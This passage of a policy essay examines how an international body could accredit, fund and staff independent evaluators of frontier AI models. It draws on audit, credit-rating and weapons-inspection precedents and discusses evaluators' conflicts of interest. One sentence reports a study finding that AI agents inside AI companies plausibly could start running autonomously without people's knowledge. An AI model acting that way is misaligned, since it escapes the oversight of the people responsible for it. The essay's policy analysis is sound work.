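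Neither a lack of skill nor the fee PIP paid fully explains why TÜV, a large and experienced certifier, missed the fraud. A more skilful auditor with no interest in the fee would still have struggled to find evidence of industrial silicone in files PIP had prepared. An unannounced visit, or a comparison of the gel PIP bought with the implants it sold, might have revealed the fraud. The EU has since required unannounced audits of medical device makers.

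AI evaluators could face the same problem if a developer gives them a prepared version of a model and safety documents. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Jefferson Public Radio's report that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists to satisfy a legal requirement. An accredited evaluator needs the right to check that the model it tested is the one customers use.

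### Certifying governments instead of evaluators

An international body could certify the national authorities that oversee evaluators instead of accrediting hundreds of evaluators itself. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a new International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify states whose regulation met them. Each state would license and inspect its own developers. To enforce the standards, states would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries and refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to them.

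This approach comes partly from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits governments' safety oversight rather than each airline. Its main attraction for AI is confidentiality, because international auditors could examine a national authority's laws, staff and case records without receiving a developer's model. Governments that would never let a foreign inspector into their leading AI company might let one examine a regulator.

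The drawback of auditing governments is that it doesn't directly check the companies they oversee. A government could have excellent laws and a well-staffed authority that is lenient with a national champion. Shipping already combines audits of governments with inspections of ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits governments, which delegate much of the ship inspection to classification societies. The breast implant maker PIP got its certificate through a national system of approved certifiers, and other European countries accepted it. When states recognise each other's certificates, one weak authority can put people at risk in all of them.

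The international body could reduce this risk by borrowing from the OPCW. It would send every national institute the same reference models each year and publish the grades, so that a certificate depended partly on demonstrated skill. It could also ask a second country's institute to repeat a sample of real evaluations, using the managed access rules that inspectors follow at sensitive sites to protect the developer's secrets. Repeating evaluations would give up some of the secrecy that made the proposal attractive, but only this measure would expose a competent authority that was protecting its own industry.

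O'Shaughnessy expects an international framework for evaluating commercial AI to be very hard to create before the United States has a domestic one. The two-level design depends even more on domestic frameworks, because the international body needs a national authority to certify, and most frontier developers are in the United States or China. Certifying 50 other countries would cover only a few of the models that worry governments most. For the system to work, the body would have to be willing to refuse to certify the United States or China, and its other members would have to stop buying AI products from any country it refused.

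## Who pays the evaluators and who chooses them

In most industries, the inspected company chooses its inspectors, pays them and decides whether to hire them again. AI developers also mostly choose their evaluators, although some evaluators refuse payment from developers. An accredited evaluator that depends on a developer for paid work can pass every blind test of competence and still write reports that favour the developer, without anyone committing fraud.

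### How honest evaluators produce biased reports

Suppose an evaluator has a $2 million contract with a developer, with a 90% chance of renewal after a favourable report and a 40% chance after an adverse one. An adverse report then lowers its expected income from renewal by $1 million, from $1.8 million to $800,000. If the contract comes up for renewal every year and the chance returns to 90% after the first renewal, the expected loss is $10 million, because losing one renewal also means losing all later ones. If a third party assigns and pays the evaluator, this loss disappears because the developer has no contract to withhold.

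An evaluator can protect its income without lying. Suppose a model breaks into a mock company network on two of 100 attempts. The testers could spend another week improving the model's tools, or they could write that it rarely succeeded and stop. Both choices are defensible, but a team worried about getting its contract renewed will find it easier to stop.

The choice of evaluator can bias the published result even if money never affects anyone's judgement. Suppose three out of ten evaluators consider a borderline model safe. A developer that knows the evaluators' reputations can hire one of the three. The report will be sincere, but the public won't learn that the other seven disagreed.

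Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they hope developers will invite them again. Developers also decide how long evaluators have to test a model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to the AEF-1 standard. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed the shortfall.

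Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond sellers paid the agencies to grade their bonds and could shop around for a better grade. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of the effect. One found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. The other compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, and found that the ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

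In a cruder example, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to keep a valuable client. Its staff also shredded Enron documents, so the misconduct went well beyond bias. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress created a body to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to companies they audited. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not agree.

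### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that different arrangements produce different reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. The regulator recertifies each audit team every two years, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors evidently weren't taking the measurements.

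Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900, which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
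3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors had reported 73% of readings as just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

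Under the new system, false reports of this kind fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on better firms joining the experiment.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average difference, and when the researchers capped the extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

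Duflo and colleagues can't attribute the results to any one of the four changes, because every plant in the new system received the whole package and the sample was too small to test each part separately. The parts also depend on one another. Even with fixed fees, a plant could look for a lenient auditor if auditors weren't randomly assigned, and a randomly assigned auditor could still skip the measurements or accept a bribe if there were no back-checks. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the researchers introduced it for all the auditors at once, so they can't rule out another change at the start of that year.

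### What carries over to AI

The comparison within audit firms is the most useful result for AI. The same firm behaved differently when its terms of work changed, so an international body can't rely on choosing honest evaluators. Forced rotation also does little if the plant chooses the replacement. Gujarat's old system failed even though the state certified auditors and made plants change them.

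A similar reform would probably have a smaller effect on AI evaluation than it had in Gujarat. Auditors there misreported on a large scale, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do anything similar. Stopping auditors from inventing readings can improve accuracy more than making borderline judgements a little stricter.

Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions. NPR reports an estimate of a few dozen AI evaluation organisations worldwide, and they specialise in different risks. Suppose five of them can test cyberattack capability, but two have ties to the developer and one is busy. That leaves two for the lottery, and the developer can cultivate good relations with both. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year when they need time to learn a client's books. Longer assignments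 would probably suit AI, since evaluators have to learn each developer's internal tools.

The back-checks would be the hardest part to reproduce in AI evaluation. A chemist from an engineering college could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet ten days later, but two AI evaluators may disagree because one missed a capability, because they prompted the model differently, or because the developer had changed it in the meantime. If a body paid evaluators for agreeing with a checker, they would learn to copy the checker's methods, making a second opinion less useful. The body could instead base pay for accuracy on tests of reference models whose hidden faults it already knows. For real models, it could have a second team reread a random sample of transcripts and repeat some tests on a frozen copy. That would catch invented or careless results but might not reveal a capability that neither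 team drew out.

Gujarat also had legal powers that an AI body might lack. A plant that refused an audit risked closure, and the regulator often punished the worst violations. Without a similar duty to accept audits, an AI developer could turn away an assigned evaluator it disliked. And if nobody acts on adverse reports, better auditing may make them more accurate without making the models safer.

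### Where AI evaluators get their money

Some developers pay their evaluators directly. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators within Anthropic, citing the urgency of the work, according to CNBC (2026). Accenture also has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, so a harsh report could put that business at risk as well as the evaluation fee. When NPR asked about this, Accenture pointed to press releases that did not mention the potential conflict of interest.

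Developers also choose evaluators they don't pay. In November 2026 OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. OpenAI set different terms for each and in many cases could approve individual team members, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine has its own conflict of interest, which it disclosed, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

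METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models, is funded by donations and says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. The companies give it free access to models and the computing power to use them. NPR reported that METR has acknowledged this gives it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Having a third party pay evaluators would therefore remove only part of the pressure on them, because a developer could still refuse to give them access again.

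The incentive has not kept METR from reporting findings that are awkward for its hosts. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running autonomously without people's knowledge. Outsiders can't know, however, whether the report would have been harsher if METR's access had been guaranteed.

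Philanthropic funding has grown quickly. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to CNBC, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay commitments over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million in October 2024, more than the contributions METR recorded for that whole year.

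Epoch AI, a non-profit that builds AI tests and tracks the industry, depends heavily on one donor, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. It has provided about 96% of the donations for which Epoch lists an amount. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from it in October 2026 alone. Epoch also does paid work for developers, including model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI.

Governments fund national institutes and some outside work. Epoch, for example, lists consultations for the EU's AI Office and the UK government. Governments don't sell frontier models, but they may want domestic companies to succeed.

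### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A developer can also pay for the test itself. In November 2024, Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems contributed by more than 60 mathematicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that OpenAI's funding became public only when the company announced a record score. Many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding. The post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that people reasonably believed the questions and answers would stay entirely private.

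Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of OpenAI's sponsorship. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the questions and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch was still preparing and for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it received shortly before OpenAI announced its score on the benchmark.

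Epoch admitted that it had communicated poorly. Its contract had always allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started, and to publish the same information.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained its model on the answers. Epoch's staff said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to, but outsiders couldn't check a verbal promise. The 50 withheld solutions allow a rough check. If a model can solve 25% of the problems without training on the answers, it would have to score about 13 percentage points higher on the other 250 than on those 50 before chance became an unlikely explanation, so a smaller advantage could easily go unnoticed.

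Disclosing OpenAI's funding would have helped the mathematicians most, since some might have declined to work for OpenAI. It would have helped readers less, because they could have discounted the score but would not have known by how much. An international body should at least refuse evidence from any evaluator whose contract lets the developer decide when to disclose its funding.

### Levies, pooled funds and state dues

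An industry levy charges every developer by a formula, regardless of what evaluators find. Koivula and Tlaie suggest contributions of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, so a company that spends $50 billion would pay $25 million. This would raise more money as the industry grows, but companies could reduce their bills by renting computing power instead of buying it. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes a report can stop paying. A compulsory levy would need national laws, since an international body can't tax companies.

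A pooled fund collects the money, then chooses and pays the evaluators. This deals with the $1 million incentive in the first example as long as the fund doesn't punish adverse reports. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, convene the fund's founders and provide the first money. An independent non-profit would then run the fund with input from industry and civil society. The developers would still share an interest in lenient evaluators and low costs, and could press for both together, so they should probably have no say over appointments or budgets. Anthropic has said that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

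An international body funded by its member states does not need money from developers. The OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency rely largely on contributions that member states pay according to their means. But governments can also use funding to apply pressure. A state that pays a fifth of the budget can delay its contribution while evaluators examine its leading company, and smaller members may not be able to cover the shortfall. The body could protect itself with a reserve large enough to finish cases already under way. It would also have to persuade finance ministries to keep increasing the budget as tests become more expensive.

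Dues from states could pay for the permanent staff and a minimum number of evaluations, while the levy covers the extra work that each new model creates. With either source of funding, an independent person or a lottery would still need to choose the evaluator.

### Limits on income, shares and later jobs

Limiting the share of income an evaluator can get from any one client would make it easier to survive losing that client. Failure First, a little-known website, proposes a maximum of 30% from any customer or funder. An evaluator with three equal clients would break this rule, because each would provide 33% of its income. An evaluator with four equal clients would comply, even if all four were frontier developers that might prefer a lenient evaluator. The limit would also hurt new organisations, which often begin with one large client or donor, so it makes more sense as a target that an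 evaluator must reach within a few years.

Personal shareholdings are easier to regulate. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* says that the organisation holds no shares in AI developers. It bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, including one held through a spouse or dependant, from evaluating that developer's systems. Epoch AI, by contrast, invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio.

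Evaluators may be unable to obey a rule that they sell their shares in AI companies immediately. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, held shares in her former employer, OpenAI, which offered only occasional chances to sell and didn't let her donate them. In 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of any OpenAI equity, which greatly reduced her financial interest in the share price but didn't eliminate it. It is safer to keep former employees off evaluations of a company until they can sell their shares in it.

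An evaluator's independence can also depend on who owns shares in it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, 19 months before OpenAI announced Goodfire as an assessor. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) says AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the work. A competitor's stake could make an evaluator too harsh. Bak-Coleman, a researcher critical of the evaluators' ties to industry, points to two American cardiology associations whose rule lets an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

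Future jobs are harder to deal with because they may create a conflict before anyone signs a contract. AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether evaluators work for the developer during the evaluation. METR could correctly answer no for its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman cites its disclosures. But the checklist should also cover job talks and recent employment and consulting. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

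An international body could ban evaluators for two years from joining a company they have assessed. For an engineer who could earn $500,000 a year more at a developer, the ban would cost $1 million, which might deter some of the best candidates. Several leading developers are also based in California, where the law voids most contracts that stop people from changing jobs, so the ban might need its own statute. A narrower rule would require evaluators to report any approach from a developer they are assessing and to leave the case before discussing a job.

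### Donors with a stake in the result

An evaluator funded by philanthropy does not have to rely on fees from clients, but it can become dependent on a donor. In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. It describes all of this money as unrestricted donations and says that no funder may control what it publishes. As of November 2026, it had carried out no paid evaluations.

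Suppose an evaluator with a $10 million budget receives the same 32% from one developer's employees, and their giving rises and falls with the value of their shares. If an adverse report halves the share price, the evaluator loses $1.6 million the following year, even if no donor complains about the report or reads it. The evaluator's managers can foresee this loss, and it may influence which model they choose to examine next.

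Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that this kind of dependence is widespread in the field. He says billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He applies a test from METR's own policy, under which the question is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. His concern is fair by that standard, but he documents relationships without showing that they changed any finding. Some donors support evaluators because of their own fears about advanced AI, and these donors may reward alarming results. A donor's influence could therefore make a report too severe as easily as too lenient.

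Transluce publishes more about its donors than AEF-1 requires, but it counts someone as a developer's employee only if that person worked there when making the donation. An engineer who left a month earlier with most of her wealth in the company's shares would not count, nor would an outside investor. An international body that accepts evidence from donor-funded evaluators should ask about major donors' stakes in developers and their competitors, regardless of where the donors work now.

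Instead of paying evaluators directly, donors could give to a pooled fund and have no say in which evaluators it pays. They might then give less, because many want to support particular people or research. If donors still give to an evaluator they choose, the fund could match those donations with money from other sources. This would keep some of the donors' support and make the evaluator less dependent on any one of them.

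## Permanent staff, secondments and experts on loan

A government can support an international body by lending it a specialist instead of giving it money. The body gets someone it might never have managed to hire, and the government has a colleague working there. A company could lend an engineer on the same terms. She would take daily instructions from the body, but the company would still decide whether to promote her.

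A secretariat can also hire its own staff or accept an expert in a donor-funded post. The table gives the usual terms, though contracts vary. The two kinds of loan overlap, and officials often call both "cost-free".

| | Direct employment | Secondment | Expert on loan paid by a donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The body | The home government or company; the body may add an allowance | A donor, usually a government, which pays the expert or reimburses the body |
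| Who instructs | The body | The body, though the home employer controls the person's later career | The body, on a task the donor has agreed to fund |
| Who can end the posting | The body | The body or the home employer | The body, or the donor by stopping the money |
| What the person may take home | Skills, but no case information | The same on paper, but she returns to an employer that may ask questions | The same, though the donor may expect reports on its project |
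| Time to fill a post | Often six months or more | Weeks or a few months | A few months if the donor has a candidate |

### UNSCOM's borrowed inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. The commission needed experts who could, for example, spot equipment that didn't belong in a pesticide factory. Most of these experts worked for governments, many in defence laboratories, and the commission had little money of its own. Buchanan (2001) recalled in *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* that governments therefore supplied and paid the professional staff. The UN paid the secretaries and accountants, plus about $100 a day for inspectors' living costs in Iraq. Buchanan, who handled public information, got his job when an acquaintance at the British Foreign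 Office asked whether he wanted it and said the ministry would pay.

By 1999 the borrowed staff had accounted for 817 of the 819 longer-range missiles Iraq had imported, and had supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel* (1999). They also uncovered a biological weapons programme whose entire existence Iraq had hidden until 1995.

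UNSCOM's inspectors formally took no instructions from their governments, but some reported to them. On one of the first inspections, in 1991, American team leaders sent their findings straight to Washington until Rolf Ekeus, the commission's first chairman, stopped them.

Two later intelligence operations did much more harm. The United States confirmed the first. At UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment to intercept the radio traffic of the Iraqi security services that were hiding weapons. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, it gave UNSCOM the information relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The rest was valuable because the same services guarded Saddam Hussein.

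Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that the United States used technicians it had lent to UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspectorate in Iraq, to spy on the Iraqi military. UNSCOM watched more than 300 Iraqi sites by remote camera, and in March 1996 it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio relay. The American technicians installed and maintained the relays. According to Gellman, they were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the relay stations to pick up ordinary Iraqi military communications. The CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman about the operation but did not tell either of the two chairmen.

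Gellman based his story on documents and unnamed officials. Ekeus doubted it because Iraqi technicians kept taking the stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that the White House would not comment on whether UNSCOM knew about the alleged spying.

A body that borrows both its technicians and their supervisors can lose a supervisor whenever the lender chooses. In Gellman's account, UNSCOM's director of operations, James Moore, clashed repeatedly with the lead engineer, who disclosed very little about his work. Moore, an American Air Force colonel, was also on loan, and Washington eventually recalled him, though Gellman doesn't say the clashes were the reason.

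The inspections had ended before the revelations appeared. UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let it back. The reports made a return under the same name very unlikely, because Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying and could now cite American newspapers.

### What UNMOVIC changed

In 1997 the General Assembly told the UN to phase out most staff whom governments lent for free, after developing countries complained that rich states were filling posts that way. In March 1999 the Security Council's panel recommended that the UN employ inspectors directly wherever it could. That December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate.

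Blix's organisational plan (United Nations, 2000) made most staff UN employees. Article 100 of the UN Charter bars them from taking instructions from any government and bars governments from trying to influence them. The plan allowed cost-free experts only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. Extra specialists would train, join a roster and get UN contracts when Blix called them up. Intelligence would come in through one office and nothing would go back, though staff could tell a government what kind of information would help. Blix told Arms Control Today that he would throw out anyone he found also working for another agency.

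Governments still provided about half of UNMOVIC's staff, and UNMOVIC found the rest through advertisements, the Mail & Guardian reported. Americans made up 10% of the team. So the reform changed the staff's contracts and payroll much more than where candidates came from.

Direct employment was also expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) put UNSCOM's budget at $25–30 million a year, and UNMOVIC's at about the same for the four months it operated in Iraq. UNSCOM's budget understates its full cost, because governments paid its professionals' salaries separately. UNMOVIC could afford to pay its own staff because it received a share of Iraq's oil revenue. An AI body without a comparable income would be tempted to borrow staff, as UNSCOM was.

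UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM, started with much less experience. By April 2000, about two thirds of UNSCOM's professionals had left, and the rest had to compete for the new jobs. According to the Arms Control Association, the founding resolution had included a passage explicitly allowing UNMOVIC to hire them, but diplomats cut it from the final text. Some governments wanted no UNSCOM veterans at all. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, refused because he thought that losing everyone who remembered earlier inspections would cause delays.

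When inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, three quarters of the roughly 270 people available had never worked there, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Inexperience marks team of inspectors*. Jonathan Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, warned that the clues to illicit production could be very subtle. The inspectors spent most of the first six weeks learning the sites and the techniques. The new contracts were only partly to blame for this loss of experience, which came mostly from the four-year gap in inspections. Blix said that most UNSCOM staff had left after the Baghdad operation collapsed.

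### Why two cases cannot settle the question

UNMOVIC's inspectors spent less than four months in Iraq and found no revived weapons programme. Searches after the American-led invasion of March 2003 found no stockpiles either. It is hard to tell whether independent staff led to this sound judgement, because nearly everything besides the staffing had changed too.

UNSCOM had already destroyed most of the weapons, so its successor, UNMOVIC, could reach the right conclusion more easily. Iraq also admitted UNMOVIC while an invasion force was gathering nearby, and UNSCOM's inspectors had seldom had such pressure behind them. Blix ended two-way intelligence sharing at the same time as he changed the staff contracts, so either reform could explain UNMOVIC's cleaner reputation.

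The lack of a known spying scandal inside UNMOVIC is also weak evidence that no spying took place. According to Gellman, installation of the hidden antennas began in 1996 and the public learned of them in 1999. A similar operation could easily have gone unnoticed during UNMOVIC's four months of inspections.

The reasoning behind direct employment is stronger than the historical comparison. A UN contract takes away the home government's power to recall an inspector or stop her pay, and gives the head of the body the power to dismiss her. It can't stop an intelligence officer from applying, and it doesn't address donated equipment. For an AI body, the nearest equivalent to the relay station is probably software. If a government or developer lends an engineer who builds the system that stores test results, the body should have its own staff read the code and control the network it runs on.

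### Cost-free experts and the ban on company secondments

The IAEA still borrows experts in a limited way. Member states support its nuclear safeguards work by paying for "cost-free experts", who typically stay for one to three years. Some have an agency contract, the cost of which the member state reimburses, and others stay on a payroll at home. Many develop instruments, write software or train staff, while the agency's own inspectors draw the conclusions about a country.

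This division keeps a donor's employees at some distance from the verdict. Donors still influence which work gets done, because a government will more readily fund a project it cares about. Rich countries can also lend more people. When the funding ends, the only person who understands a piece of software may go home. An AI body could use experts on loan to build a secure testing facility or a set of reference models, provided that a permanent employee worked with each one and could take over.

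The World Health Organization (WHO) does not accept secondments from private companies, under a framework for dealing with outside organisations that its member states adopted in 2016. The WHO works with drug and food companies but also writes guidance that affects their sales. Universities, charities and foundations may lend it staff for up to two years, but only for technical work and not in management or other sensitive posts. The organisation treats a charity as a company if companies have enough influence over the charity.

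That last provision would matter in AI, where some evaluators depend on donations from developers' employees. The ban still allows industry experts to join the staff. An engineer can resign from her company, apply for an advertised post and become an ordinary employee, but she can't inspect the industry while a developer holds her job open. This slows recruitment, because a company could lend five engineers next month, but five resignations would take much longer to arrange.

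### Seven years and out

A body that employs experts directly has to decide how long they should stay. The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, normally limits professional staff to seven years. Limited terms let people of more nationalities serve and bring in people with recent knowledge. They also prevent officials from building up personal control over an area of work for decades.

If inspectors arrive at a steady rate and all serve the full seven years, the body loses one in seven of them every year, and the average inspector has three and a half years' experience. A team of 14 loses two people a year, each of whom may have been the only member who had seen a particular kind of plant.

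Member states noticed the loss and have made exceptions for over a decade. They first let the OPCW rehire former inspectors, which its Executive Council later called "a critical requirement to ensure continuity". One vacancy notice, OPCW's *Inspector (P-4) Rehire*, required a break in service and capped the second term at three years. In 2023 the members conceded that the policy might limit the secretariat's ability "to optimally deliver on its mandate" (OPCW, 2023) and allowed one-year extensions for up to ten people.

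The OPCW (2025) then made up to 20 posts available to former staff, who can return once for another seven years, normally after three years away. Members have kept the principle that nobody makes a career there, but have spent years negotiating exceptions to it. They will review the policy in 2027.

An AI body would face this problem more acutely, because its staff need two kinds of knowledge that go out of date at different rates. An engineer's knowledge of the latest training methods may be stale within a year, while knowing how to interview a nervous employee or spot a gap in a data centre's logs stays useful for a long time. The body could sensibly give investigators, lawyers and security staff long contracts and hire model specialists for two or three years, with a right to reapply after a period working elsewhere. The OPCW's experience suggests that the first staff rules should include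 this right.

A roster could supply extra people at short notice. The Herald reported that UNMOVIC's roster had about 350 trained experts in 63 countries, who cost nothing from day to day. After the Security Council closed the commission in 2007, Buchanan expected the roster to deteriorate. An AI roster would deteriorate even while the body that kept it was running, unless its members kept testing new models.

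### Hiring from developers

National AI institutes already recruit from the companies they test. The UK's AI Security Institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. In 2024 the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, appointed former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety.

These bodies compete for staff with developers that pay very high salaries. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical posts at between £65,000 and £145,000, and more than half of the top figure was a special allowance on top of civil service pay. Most American federal salaries are capped at a little under $200,000. A leading developer can offer an experienced researcher several times as much, including shares. UN salaries are usually free of national income tax, but that is not nearly enough to close the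 gap. People who accept these jobs tend to care about the work, have already made money, or want experience before moving to a developer.

Experts recruited from industry may own shares in the companies they evaluate. When the British government chose the investor Ian Hogarth in 2023 to lead the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, he had stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build large models.

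General public-service rules cover most of these moves. In the United States it is a crime for an official to work on a matter that affects her own or her spouse's finances. She must normally wait one year before working on cases that involve a former employer, or two years if that employer gave her an unusual parting payment. If she has to sell shares, she can postpone the capital gains tax. After she leaves, she may never represent a company before the government on a specific case she handled, though she may work for that company.

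British civil servants need permission to take some outside jobs for up to two years after leaving. The government can impose a delay or conditions but has limited means to enforce them. Staff of the EU's AI Office must notify the Commission of new jobs for two years after leaving, and the Commission can forbid any that conflict with its interests. The Commission also borrows national experts, mostly from public bodies, who stay on their home employer's payroll.

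These laws would largely not apply to an international secretariat, so it would need its own staff rules. Current proposals contain little detail about them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) defines inspectors as employees of the verification authority, but gives the example of an authority "staffed by representatives from certain signatory countries". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that an international agency could grow out of the network of national institutes. Such an agency would very likely begin with borrowed staff, as UNSCOM did.

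### Does the next job corrupt the present one?

Research on other regulators is mixed on whether officials who later move to industry are more lenient beforehand. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the US securities regulator and found that those who left to defend companies had, on average, been tougher enforcers than their peers.

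Both results make sense if people work to impress whoever might hire them. A law firm wants someone who has shown she can build a difficult case, and courts and newspapers can see her do it. A patent examiner makes hundreds of small decisions that few people check, and an applicant may remember a generous one. An AI inspector's work could resemble either. If she decides alone how long to keep probing a model, nobody will notice if she stops early. She has more to gain from a reputation for rigour if she makes that decision with someone from a different background and they record their reasons.

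### Rules for an engineer who comes and goes

The following rules are a proposal drawn from these precedents. They apply to an engineer who leaves an AI developer to join the international body and may want to return.

1. She resigns before she starts. The developer may not pay her, promise her a job or let her remaining shares vest while she works for the body.
2. She sells her shares in developers and their main suppliers within 90 days. Until she has sold them, she works on no developer's case.
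3. For two years she takes no part in cases about her former employer. The case team may send her written questions, and her answers go into the file.
4. She reports any job approach from a developer within two days and leaves that developer's cases.
5. After leaving, she waits six months before joining any developer whose case she worked on in her last year. The body pays her salary while she waits.
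6. She keeps companies' secrets permanently, and test questions for as long as the body uses them.

The second rule covers every developer because shares in one company also give her a financial interest in how its rivals fare. A blind trust wouldn't help, since she would know it held a single company's stock. Some private companies let staff sell shares only occasionally, so member states should require developers to buy back the shares of anyone who joins the body, at the price of the last sale. Meanwhile, she could train colleagues or build reference models.

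The written questions in the third rule let the case team use some of what she knows about the company's models. She would still owe her former employer confidentiality, so the states' agreement would have to release her from that duty on matters the body is entitled to investigate.

A waiting period before staff can join a developer they have recently inspected is easier to accept if the body pays them during it. At a salary of $200,000, six months costs $100,000. If ten people a year leave for such developers, the total is $1 million, which a body with a serious testing budget could afford. Staff will still remember a rival's training method after the wait, but some of what they know will be less valuable. Californian law would probably prevent the body from enforcing the wait against them, so national laws should instead forbid developers to hire them before it ends.

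Confidentiality is the weakest of the six. A former inspector can keep every document secret and still steer her new team away from an approach she watched fail at a competitor, and nobody could prove she had done so. The body can reduce the damage by showing each inspector only what her case requires and by not sending the same person to every leading developer.

### Whether anyone would be left

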